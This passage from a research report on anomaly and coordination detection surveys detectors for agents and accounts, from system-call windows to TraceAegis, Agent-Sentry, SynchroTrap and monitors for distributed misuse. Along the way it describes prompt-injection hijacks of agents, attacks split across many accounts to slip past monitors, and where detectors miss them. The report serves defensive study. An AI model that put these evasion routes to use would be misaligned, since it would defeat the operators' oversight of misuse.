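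Hofmeyr and colleagues tested five successful attacks on three programs, using windows of ten calls. All five attacks produced windows that were not in the baseline, and four produced a window that differed from every normal one in at least half its positions. The weakest signal came from an attack that overwrote files through an old feature of sendmail, which produced only seven unfamiliar windows in one run. These results don't measure false alarms, because the researchers generated the normal runs themselves and put all of them into the baseline.

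To measure false alarms, they recorded the printing program on 77 machines at MIT for two weeks. They built baselines from 700 randomly chosen print jobs and tested them on the remaining 2,066, with the threshold just low enough to catch the one known attack on the program. The detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the baseline roughly halved that rate. When they used the first 700 jobs instead, the detector raised only six false alarms, three of which came from a missing system file that an administrator would have wanted to know about.

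That is a good result, but it comes from one program and one attack. Two false alarms a day would also be much harder to tolerate if every program on every machine produced that many.

Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter's *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999) reported a broader comparison that included more complex models and used nine data sets from eight programs.

### Markov models

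The window method treats a window that occurred once in a million normal actions exactly like one that occurs in every session. A Markov model uses frequencies instead. It estimates the probability of each action given the last one:

P(*b* | *a*) = (number of times *b* followed *a*) / (number of times anything followed *a*)

In the three harmless sessions above, four actions followed a query: two file reads, one shell command and one file write. The model therefore gives a file read after a query a probability of 0.5, and a shell command or a file write 0.25 each. An action that has never followed another would get a probability of zero, so in practice the model adds a small amount to every count.

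The detector can score a session by averaging −log P over its transitions. With natural logarithms, a transition with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7, and one with probability 0.002 contributes 6.2. The window method would accept the rarer transition if it had occurred even once in the baseline.

The simplest Markov model uses only the last action to predict the next, so it can miss a rare sequence made up of common transitions. Suppose the agent also fixes code, and often runs a test in the shell and then looks up the error on the web. Shell-to-web transitions are now common, and so are query-to-shell transitions. A theft that goes query, shell, web therefore looks normal at each step, although the three actions have never occurred in that sequence. Conditioning on the last two actions solves this but requires more data. With five tools, the number of probabilities to estimate rises from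 25 to 125. With 50 tools, it rises from 2,500 to 125,000, most of which would be based on few observations or none.

A hidden Markov model is meant to avoid this by assuming that the process moves between a limited number of unobserved states. For an agent, these might correspond to gathering information, running code and writing up results, although the model learns the states from data and doesn't label them. Each state has its own probabilities for the next action and the next state.

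### Simple and complex models compared

Warrender and colleagues compared four models: the window method, a version that also treated very rare windows as mismatches, a program that learned rules for predicting the next call, and a hidden Markov model. The first three usually used windows of six calls. They raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows were mismatches, because attacks tended to produce mismatches close together.

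With thresholds chosen to catch more than 95% of attacks on average, the rule learner detected 95.3% and the other three models each detected 96.9%. All the misses were in a login program with a back door, and some of its test runs never used the back door. False-positive rates varied by orders of magnitude between programs, but different models tended to have similar rates on the same program. Sendmail, the most complicated program, had among the highest false-positive rates.

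Warrender and colleagues found that the model that treated rare windows as suspicious consistently did worse than the other three, none of which was clearly best. This counts against the intuition behind probability scores, that rare behaviour is suspicious, because much of a program's rare behaviour is harmless. Training the hidden Markov model on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods, and did not consistently improve the results.

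The false-positive rates here are per window or per call. A typical run had on the order of 1,000 system calls, so a rate of 0.1% means roughly one false alarm per run.

### Predicting the next event

The rule learner in that comparison was an early form of next-event prediction, in which a detector predicts the next event and counts its wrong predictions. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, makes the predictions with a neural network that reads a short stretch of recent log entries and gives every possible type of next entry a probability. If the actual entry is not among the few most likely, DeepLog treats it as an anomaly. Because the network can learn from longer and more varied contexts, it does not need a separate count for every combination of earlier events. DeepLog reported precision and recall of around 95% on logs from a distributed file system, and many similar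 systems followed.

Later re-evaluations were less encouraging. In 2022, Van-Hoang Le and Hongyu Zhang retested five deep-learning detectors, including DeepLog, and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers had chosen the training data. Training on a random sample from the whole period lets a model learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on, which a detector in real use cannot do. In 2023, Max Landauer and colleagues examined six public log data sets commonly used to test sequence detectors. Most of the anomalies did not involve unusual order, and simple techniques could find them, for example by checking for types of entry that never occur in normal logs.

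Sequence detectors have a general problem, which is that a window of actions can be new either because familiar actions occurred in a new order or just because it contains an unfamiliar action. In the second case, checking each action against a list of familiar ones would have worked equally well.

### Impostors and typed commands

People's actions are less regular than a program's, because no fixed code determines what they do next. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) tested whether a detector could recognise when someone was using another person's account from the commands they typed. They collected commands from 50 Unix users, inserted other people's commands into the records, and compared six methods in a blinded experiment.

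In 2002, Roy Maxion and Tahlia Townsend applied a naive Bayes classifier to the same data. It multiplies the probabilities of the commands in a block and ignores their order. The table compares it with two of the original six methods. The uniqueness method also ignores order, and gives most weight to commands that few other users type. The rates are for blocks of 100 commands.

| Method | Uses order | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
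| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step Markov model | yes | 69% | 6.7% |
| Uniqueness | no | 39% | 1.4% |
| Naive Bayes, updated over time | no | 62% | 1.3% |

The rows use different thresholds, so they do not give an exact ranking. Still, naive Bayes had a detection rate only seven percentage points lower than the Markov model's, and it raised about a fifth as many false alarms. Most of the useful evidence seems to have been in which commands people typed, and how often, rather than in their order.

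The "impostors" in the test were ordinary users doing their own work, so the test measured how well a method could tell users apart, which is slightly different from detecting harm. A real intruder might type quite different commands, or could copy the habits of the account's owner to avoid detection.

An agent that follows a fixed workflow, such as checking invoices in five steps, should act in a fairly regular order. A general assistant that accepts any request probably resembles a Unix user more than it resembles sendmail. Before building a detector, an operator can check how regular an agent is by counting the new windows that each additional harmless session adds. Warrender and colleagues stopped adding normal runs to their baselines once the average had stayed below one new window per ten runs. If an agent never gets near that rate, an unfamiliar window is only weak evidence of misbehaviour.

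### TraceAegis: templates of normal workflows

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for agents that follow workflows. The detector reads a log from a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. It still uses content, because the log contains each tool's inputs and outputs as well as the order of the calls.

The detector learns from normal sessions in three steps:

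1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears. If two tools sometimes occur in one order and sometimes in the other, they can share a level, so that swapping them does not count as an anomaly.
2. It splits each session into short paths through the levels. A clinic agent that looks up symptoms, gets recommended departments and then contacts both orthopaedics and psychiatry yields two paths, one for each department.
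3. A language model summarises the inputs and outputs along each path as conditions, for example that a referral to orthopaedics follows knee or arm pain.

TraceAegis splits each new session in the same way and checks the order of actions, raising an alarm if any path is new. If all the paths are familiar, a language model checks the content to see whether the conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that submits purchasing requests. Each agent had 1,300 harmless and 300 anomalous sessions. Half of the anomalous sessions had new sequences of actions, caused by malicious tool responses or requests outside the agent's purpose. The other half had familiar sequences but mismatched content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. The table shows how many anomalies DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language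 model, found on its own and as part of TraceAegis.

| Anomalous sessions, 150 in each row | Model alone | With TraceAegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic, new sequence | 120 | 141 |
| Clinic, familiar sequence | 113 | 148 |
| Purchasing, new sequence | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing, familiar sequence | 84 | 130 |

Liu and colleagues do not state a false-positive rate, but their precision and accuracy figures imply about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent, which is high for a service with many sessions. Most of the anomalies with familiar sequences are routing mistakes rather than attacks, so the results may not apply to an offender trying to steal something.

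The learned templates clearly helped, but it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the order of actions. When Liu and colleagues removed the content conditions, the detection rate for the clinic agent fell only from 96% to 92%. This test doesn't isolate order, though, because the reduced version must still have relied on content. It caught 275 of the 300 anomalies, but only 150 of the 300 had new sequences, so at least 125 of those it caught had familiar ones. A detector that only checked whether a sequence was familiar could not have caught them.

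A company's internal security exercise gives better evidence that checking the order of actions works. The exercise targeted an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages, ending with a runtime check and then a report. In one attack, a hidden payload in a public code repository made the agent write its report before the runtime check. A detector can recognise this swap without reading any content, as long as the agent's workflow is fixed. In the exercise, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94%. However, Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it, and the testers had designed the 140 cases to disturb the sequence.

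### Agent-Sentry: where the arguments came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on indirect prompt injection. Its system checks each action that has an outside effect, such as sending an email or a payment, before it happens. The check uses the user's prompt, the earlier tool calls, and the value and source of every argument. If the agent is about to send money, for instance, the check takes into account whether the account number came from the user or from a stranger's email.

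A classifier made of many small decision trees first estimates the probability that an action is malicious. The system allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. For probabilities in between, it compares sensitive values with a list of values from earlier harmless sessions. If this comparison doesn't settle the decision, a language model makes it after reading the user's request and excerpts from the retrieved text. In the main test, the classifier made 96% of decisions by itself, and the language model made 3%.

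Unlike the window method, this classifier learns from examples of attacks as well as harmless behaviour. It uses 17 features. Five describe the session so far: the action's position, the number of earlier retrievals, the number of earlier actions, the number of retrievals since the last action, and the number of different tools used. None of these five records the order in which tools were used. The other 12 describe the arguments, such as the share that came from untrusted sources or the number that match the text of a retrieved document.

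Sequeira and Iqbal also tried a version with hand-written checks in place of the classifier. Some of these checks are much closer to the method of Forrest and colleagues. One gives a warning if the current action has never directly followed the previous one in a harmless session, and another compares sequences of up to four preceding tools.

They tested both versions on 5,380 recorded sessions, 2,081 of which contained successful attacks, from seven simulated agents, including banking, travel and coding assistants. For the main test, they kept all wordings of the same task together, in either the training data or the test data. They then applied the systems trained on these sessions to the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two public benchmarks for prompt injection that use the same agents and tools.

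| Test | First stage | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks of the same kind | classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| New tasks of the same kind | hand-written checks | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Original benchmark tasks | classifier | 90.9% | 35.6% |
| Original benchmark tasks | hand-written checks | 95.0% | 20.9% |

The results on the original tasks are probably the better guide to what happens when users change their habits. The tools were the same, but users more often told the agent to take details from a file, as in "read this file and pay the bill". Harmless sessions then followed the same pattern as attacks, because the account numbers came from an untrusted source. Some also used tools in new sequences. The classifier blocked more than a third of the harmless sessions.

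In the paper's more favourable headline result, the hand-written version blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions, but its rules had been fitted to those same sessions. On separate sessions from the same benchmarks, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions.

The source of a tool call's argument is hard to classify as behaviour or content. A program can trace an account number in a payment to the same number in an email without interpreting either. But the detector needs the text to do this, so the approach fails when the operator has not recorded it. Someone also has to decide which tools are untrusted and which arguments are sensitive. Rephrasing the planted instructions does little to help an attacker. Across three different wordings, the system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks.

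Sequeira and Iqbal also depend on the agent to report where each argument came from. They check some of these reports against the text of earlier tool results, but acknowledge that a hijacked agent could still mislead the system.

### How to measure the value of order

Sequeira and Iqbal did not test Agent-Sentry's five session features separately, so their tests do not show what these features contribute. Because most of the features describe arguments, content and data flow probably contribute most to detection. Order probably matters more for TraceAegis, at least for agents with fixed workflows.

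Researchers could test whether a detector relies on the order of actions by training it on tool names alone, then shuffling the actions within every session, harmless and harmful, and training it again. Shuffling removes the order but keeps the number of times each tool appears. If the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate hardly changed, the detector had been relying on which tools appeared and how often, as naive Bayes did with typed commands. Neither agent study reports such a test.

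The result would also depend on what counts as an action. Many coding agents do nearly everything through a shell, so their sequence of tools is one shell call after another, and shuffling it changes nothing. A detector would have to record the programs that each command starts, or their system calls. The order of these may be informative, but an agent can write and run new programs in every session, so it lacks the fixed code that made sendmail predictable.

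## Linking activity across accounts and agents

The detectors described so far judge one account or session at a time, so an offender can try to avoid them by spreading a campaign over many accounts. Account A-207, in the event record near the start, stood out because it uploaded 61 MB when its average was 2 MB. If forty accounts had split the upload, each would have sent about 1.5 MB, which is below that average, and a volume limit would have caught none of them. But forty accounts sending data to the same unfamiliar host in one morning would still be unlikely to happen by chance. People who split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit leave a similar pattern (see "Offenders who adapt to the thresholds").

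Linkage means inferring that several accounts or agents are run by the same party or work together. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) describes how researchers studying automated social-media accounts moved from judging accounts individually to looking for groups. They could detect a group even if its members had no explicit connection, because the members' activity rose and fell together.

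### Turning shared traces into a graph

A detector can link accounts without reading any prompts. Shared payment details are the most direct evidence. Two accounts paid for with the same card probably have the same owner, though a company may also use one card to pay for 500 employees. A shared network address is weaker evidence, since thousands of people can share one address through an office, a mobile network or a proxy. Similar timing and targets are weaker still. Two accounts that contact the same website in the same hour may be unrelated, so a detector needs many such coincidences to link them.

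*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) sets out the usual procedure:

1. The analyst chooses a trace that would be suspicious if accounts shared it, such as a card number or a combination of target and hour.
2. A program draws a graph with accounts on one side and traces on the other, and connects each account to the traces it has left.
3. It converts this into a graph of accounts alone, in which two accounts have a link if they share traces. More shared traces make a stronger link.
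4. It searches for clusters of accounts with many strong links between them, which people can then examine.

In *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, Hooi, Shin and colleagues searched a graph of 1.47 billion Twitter follower links for suspicious groups. Their algorithm was designed to work even when the accounts also behave normally to blend in. It found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

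### CopyCatch

A Facebook user can "Like" the Page of a business or public figure only once, so anyone who sells fake Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to get, so sellers tend to reuse them for different customers. The detector in *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) exploits this reuse, and needs only a record of which account Liked which Page and when.

The detector looks for at least *n* accounts that all Liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within a window of length 2Δ*t*. Each Page has its own window, so accounts that Like one Page together in January and another together in July still match. A seller of Likes therefore can't avoid detection by pausing between customers. A looser definition lets each account miss a few of the Pages.

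Finding every such group exactly would take far too long, so CopyCatch searches from random starting points:

1. It picks a Like at random and finds other accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time.
2. It checks which other Pages these accounts Liked at about the same time as each other, and adds Pages until it has *m*.
3. It keeps the accounts that match on enough of these Pages, moves each Page's window to the average time of their Likes, and again chooses the *m* Pages that most of them share.
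4. It repeats the third step several times, and flags the group if it has at least *n* accounts.

Beutel and colleagues ran this search on up to 10.4 billion Likes. To check how much it missed, they ran it 20 times on 3.3 billion Likes, with 1,000 new starting points each time. After the eleventh run, on average only 13% of the accounts each run caught were new, so the search had probably found most of the groups it was able to find. They also planted attacks in artificial data, where a single run caught nearly all the accounts in large attacks, with no false positives, but had trouble detecting attacks of the minimum size, 50 accounts and 25 Pages.

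The CopyCatch paper doesn't report how many accounts the algorithm caught on Facebook. It examines 22 randomly chosen clusters and concludes that all 22 involved deceit. That is good precision, but with a sample this small, up to 13% of clusters could still be false alarms, at 95% confidence. Only five clusters consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 used real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions.

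The method also limits how many Likes a seller can deliver without being caught. Beutel and colleagues give an example with *n* = 20 accounts, *m* = 5 Pages and a window of one week (Facebook keeps its real settings secret). A seller with 1,000 accounts who serves 100 customers one after another can use all 1,000 accounts for the first four Pages, but only 19 for each of the other 96. That makes 5,824 Likes instead of 100,000, and afterwards the seller can add only about three Likes a day to each Page. A seller who assigned accounts to Pages more cleverly could do better. Finding the best possible assignment is a version of a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote.

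### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch assumes that an account acts on each target only once, but an agent may query the same database or log in from the same address hundreds of times. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, dealt with repeated actions in a system called SynchroTrap, which they also deployed at Facebook. It reduces every action to an account, a time and one other field, which can be a target or a network address. Two actions match if this field is the same and the times are close enough, for example within an hour. The similarity of accounts A and B over a week is then

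matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

The Jaccard similarity between two accounts or agents, A and B, is the number of actions they share divided by the number of distinct actions that either took. It runs from 0 to 1. If A took 30 distinct actions and B took 20, and 15 of them match, the similarity is 15/35, or 0.43.

SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats all accounts connected by a chain of links as one cluster. This is fast, but it can put accounts with little in common into the same cluster, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. SynchroTrap also discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Facebook's security team chose that limit because nearly all accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

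The table shows the results for August 2013. Facebook's security specialists estimated the precision by inspecting random samples.

| Type of action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page Likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

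In total, SynchroTrap caught 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook already had other detectors for Page Likes, follows and logins, and many of these detectors looked for abrupt changes in activity. They had missed 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught in these three categories. This is the best evidence in this field that group behaviour can expose accounts that look ordinary individually.

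Despite its high precision, SynchroTrap could still have missed most campaigns. Cao and colleagues could not measure its detection rate because nobody knew how many malicious accounts there were, and it would always have missed a campaign with 150 accounts. Detection was also slow. The weekly job took up to 15 hours on a cluster of 200 machines, even though SynchroTrap compared only accounts that shared a target or an address.

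Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target undetected, even if the attacker has an unlimited supply. The limit is too high to be useful. With one-hour windows and a week of data, it is about 10⁴⁹ accounts.

### Coincidences among a million accounts

A group detector compares so many pairs of accounts that very unlikely coincidences become common. Suppose two unrelated accounts contact the same target in the same hour with probability 0.01 on any given day, and that days are independent. The probability that they coincide on five days out of five is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But a million accounts form

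1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ pairs

so about 50 pairs will coincide on all five days by chance. Requiring a sixth coincidence reduces this to about 0.5.

| Requirement | Expected matches by chance |
| --- | --- |
| Two accounts coincide on 5 days out of 5 | 50 |
| Two accounts coincide on 6 days out of 6 | 0.5 |
| Two accounts coincide on at least 5 days out of 10 | 12,000 |
| Three accounts coincide on 5 days out of 5 | 0.002 |

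The third row shows that the number of opportunities matters as much as the number of coincidences. A detector that searches a long history for any five matches will find thousands of innocent pairs. The last row assumes a third account also has a 1% chance each day of matching the other two. Requiring one more account then helps much more than requiring one more day, which is one reason CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for large groups.

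These numbers are correct only if accounts act independently, and a shared cause can make many accounts act at the same time. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts run the same commercial coding agent, which checks the same software repository at the same hour every day. Those accounts form about 50 million pairs, and every pair coincides every day. Raising the threshold from five coincidences to six, or even sixty, would not remove any of these pairs, because all their coincidences have the same harmless cause. A new software release or an outage can also produce coincidences between accounts that otherwise have nothing in common.

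Popular network addresses can link too many accounts. Cao and colleagues found that more than 100,000 Facebook users logged in from each of a few addresses on a single day. If a detector linked every pair of accounts that shared an address, just one of these would create about five billion links. Agents probably share addresses even more than people do, since many of them run in the same few companies' data centres.

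Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for popularity in two ways. They first give each item, such as a hashtag, a link or a shared post, the weight

ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. Among a million accounts, an item that three accounts used has a weight of 12.7, while one that 100,000 used has a weight of 2.4. The items serve only as labels, so this is still a behavioural statistic.

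The second correction is for how active the accounts are. Two busy accounts will share many items by chance, so the researchers simulated pairs of equally busy accounts that picked items at random, in proportion to the items' popularity. They then counted how often a simulated pair was at least as similar as the real one. Two pairs of accounts from a Cuban influence operation each had a similarity of about 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the less active pair, fewer than 1% of simulated pairs were that similar. For the more active pair, over 90% were, so its similarity was not evidence of coordination.

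Silva and colleagues tested several versions of the method on nine influence operations. The best had an average AUROC of about 0.75, but the results ranged from nearly 1 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. The test excluded accounts with too little activity, including about half of those in the operations. About half of the roughly 10,000 remaining accounts were harmful, a far higher share than on a real service.

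The simulation also doesn't correct for shared interests. Supporters of one football club share many of the same items without coordinating, and agents that do the same job for different customers would show similar overlap. A detector for agents would probably have to compare accounts within groups that do similar work, as peer-relative limits do.

### Coordinated copying of AI models

The best-documented example of an AI company linking activity across accounts concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

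| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request metadata, infrastructure indicators, timing that fitted its product plans |

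Anthropic also used correlations between network addresses, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

The average is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily reach. Some accounts made far more: Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged thousands each. Even so, a limit low enough to stop most of the 24,000 accounts would probably have stopped many honest customers too.

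Anthropic also relied heavily on content. It uses classifiers to look for requests meant to draw out the model's reasoning. One example prompt looked like an ordinary request for data analysis, but became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic does not report how many of the accounts it could have found from behaviour alone, or how many honest accounts it wrongly linked. False links are a real risk because one proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

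Copying a model is relatively easy to catch with group detection because it requires a huge number of exchanges. Somebody who wants an agent's help with a single break-in may need only three accounts, which are too few to form a conspicuous cluster.

The campaigns seem to have grown since February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report from September, attributes 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, cites early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This reduction isn't a detection rate.

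### Monitors that group requests by content

A service can also combine evidence by reading several requests together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied users who spread a harmful project over many requests in separate conversations, so that each request looked innocuous. The researchers' monitor scores each of a user's requests, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. With the open-weight model Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model they had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision fell when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's traffic.

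This monitor reads content at every step, so its results are evidence for grouping but not for using behavioural statistics. It also does not link accounts, because it assumes that the service can already trace all of a user's requests to one person.

A year later, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) described a monitor that groups activity from different accounts. The monitor converts the text of each request and its context into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then uses these numbers to cluster the request with earlier ones from any account. A language model reviews requests from a cluster together when one looks suspicious enough or when the cluster has accumulated several moderately suspicious ones. About 99% of requests skip this review and are processed with almost no delay.

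The researchers tested the monitor on simulated attacks hidden among harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Detection rate, requests judged separately | Detection rate, requests grouped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75.0% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | 55% | 65.8% |

In the second row, both monitors wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. In the first row, the false-positive rates were between 2.35% and 3.09%. Grouping helps, but Brown and colleagues report that its advantage shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. A major AI service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

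Because the clusters depend on similarity of meaning, they can miss connections between parts of a project that have little in common. Payment details, addresses and timing could still link the accounts. A combined monitor could use these signals to choose which accounts to compare, then read their requests together, instead of comparing every pair of accounts.

### Identity checks and their price

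*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service cannot tell from requests alone whether accounts it cannot link are pooling the answers they receive. A better language model would not solve this, because the missing information is about what happens outside the service. The paper proposes several ways to obtain or replace this information, including reliable identity checks, payment records, reputation, and making new accounts costly.

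Charging for new accounts is the simplest of these measures. At $10 per account, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents for each of 16 million exchanges. A company trying to copy a leading model could probably afford that. A fee would deter people who run scams with small profits, but also students and people in poor countries. It works better if the service detects bad accounts quickly, since the offender then has to pay for every replacement.

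Verified identity can stop one person from openly holding hundreds of accounts. Anthropic reports that it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. But users who verify their identity lose their anonymity. Somebody asking about an illness, an abusive partner or wrongdoing at work may not want to show a passport first, and some people have no suitable documents. The service also has to protect a database that connects names to very personal conversations.

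Linking accounts intrudes on privacy even if nobody reads the prompts. To compare accounts, a service has to keep payment details, addresses and times, and the resulting graph may reveal who works or lives with whom. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues also mention, could reduce this intrusion by letting people prove cryptographically that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

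None of this stops offenders who use other people's accounts, as 17 of the 22 clusters in CopyCatch's sample did. When Facebook's security team classified accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing rogue apps, only 28.6% were fake, while malware and social engineering accounted for another 64.3%. The reported percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small. A hijacked account passes any identity check that its owner has passed, so the service has to rely on the account's behaviour again.

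A company that runs many agents itself knows which agents are its own, but it may still need to find out which of them are working together, as in the Hugging Face intrusion ("What happens after an alarm, and what agent incidents show"). Similar behaviour is poor evidence that agents are working together, since agents with the same model, tools and instructions will act alike without any contact. A record showing that one agent wrote a file and another soon read it would be better evidence, especially if neither agent's task required that file.

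## Tests of agent monitors with and without content

Several researchers have run detectors with and without access to text on the same agent sessions. The detectors that read the text usually did much better. The size of their advantage is uncertain because most of these experiments used artificial sessions in which the wording, and sometimes the behaviour, revealed the attack.

### Metadata compared with content

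Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, made the most direct comparison, using 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from a public benchmark called RAS-Eval. The agents worked on 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search. Zavrak trained the same kind of classifier on two descriptions of each tool call:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, and the length of the response. A hash turns a text into a number that is always the same for the same text but reveals nothing about its meaning.
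- **Content:** the text of the arguments and the response, which a small language model converted into lists of numbers that represent meaning.

The metadata are behavioural statistics, since they use names and arguments only as labels. The classifier was a neural network that treated a session as a graph. It linked consecutive calls, and it also linked a call to a later one if text from the first call's response reappeared in the later call's arguments. Even the metadata version therefore used a little content. The results below are for tasks that were not in the training data.

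| Information | Classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | graph network | 0.640 |
| Content | same graph network | 0.917 |
| Content | neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Content | tree ensemble | 0.975 |

The fair comparison is between 0.640 and 0.917, because Zavrak reports no tree ensemble trained on metadata. The metadata result is also imprecise, since it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 0.106, which is too large to show whether the detector is nearly useless or mediocre.

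The nature of the attacks explains much of the gap. In 82% of them the attacker altered both arguments and responses, in 11% only responses, and in 7% only arguments. An attacker might replace one file path with another, or change "true" to "false" in the result of a safety check. The agent can then call the same tools in the same order as in an honest session, and a hash of the new path does not by itself show that the path was changed.

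RAS-Eval is therefore a hard test for behavioural statistics, and it provides little evidence about how well they detect attacks that need extra actions, such as stealing a database. Zavrak's metadata would have been poor at detecting those too. Response length is capped at 10,000 characters, so the 212 MB query in the event record near the start would look the same as a response of a few pages. The metadata also contain no times, call rates or account histories, so the 0.640, which comes from three features of single sessions, doesn't show how well those would work.

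Detectors that used content did not always work well either. In one run, the graph network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. On ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best content detector had an AUROC of 0.78. Zavrak gives no metadata result for ATBench.

The content results on RAS-Eval may also be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions came from a single model, glm-4-flash. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify this model, but a detector that reads text might recognise the model's writing style and so appear to detect attacks.

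### The task-memorisation error

When Zavrak split the sessions at random instead of by task, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. With content, the AUROC for the same type of network rose from 0.891 to 0.992. A random split puts sessions of the same task in both the training and test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognise the task instead of the attack.

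Suppose a dataset has 100 sessions of a calendar task, 90 of them attacked, and 100 sessions of a search task, ten of them attacked. A detector that knows nothing about attacks could reach an AUROC of 0.90 by giving every calendar session a high score and every search session a low one. On a new task, it would do no better than guessing.

An operator whose agent repeats the same few tasks may want a detector to learn what is normal for each one, and a random split is closer to that situation. But a test on a random split can't show how much of a detector's score comes from this useful knowledge and how much comes from accidents in how researchers built the dataset. Intrusion detection researchers had a similar problem with their public datasets (see "Learning what normal behaviour looks like").

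The size of the error depends on the dataset. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the same change on *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions with email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. A detector that only counted tool calls scored 0.777 on a mixed split and 0.788 on new tasks. All tasks in a domain share the same tools, so recognising the tools doesn't reveal the task.

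New tools were a much bigger problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names from a detector trained on sequences of them, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A version trained with some names hidden scored 0.794 when all of them were hidden. Agents often acquire new tools, so an operator should probably run this check before trusting any detector that relies on tool names.

### Richer behavioural features

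Abbasi and colleagues' test was also more favourable to behavioural detection than Zavrak's. Their simplest detector used ten features, including the number of calls, the variety of tools, immediate repeats, the share of calls that write or send something, and the length of tool responses. They compared it with more complex detectors on AgentDrift and on recorded runs from AgentDojo. The last row is for a language model that was not trained on either benchmark. Its prompt, which is published, includes the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tools' responses.

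| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.741 |
| The same, plus counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.797 |
| The same ten, plus the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.840 |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.996 |
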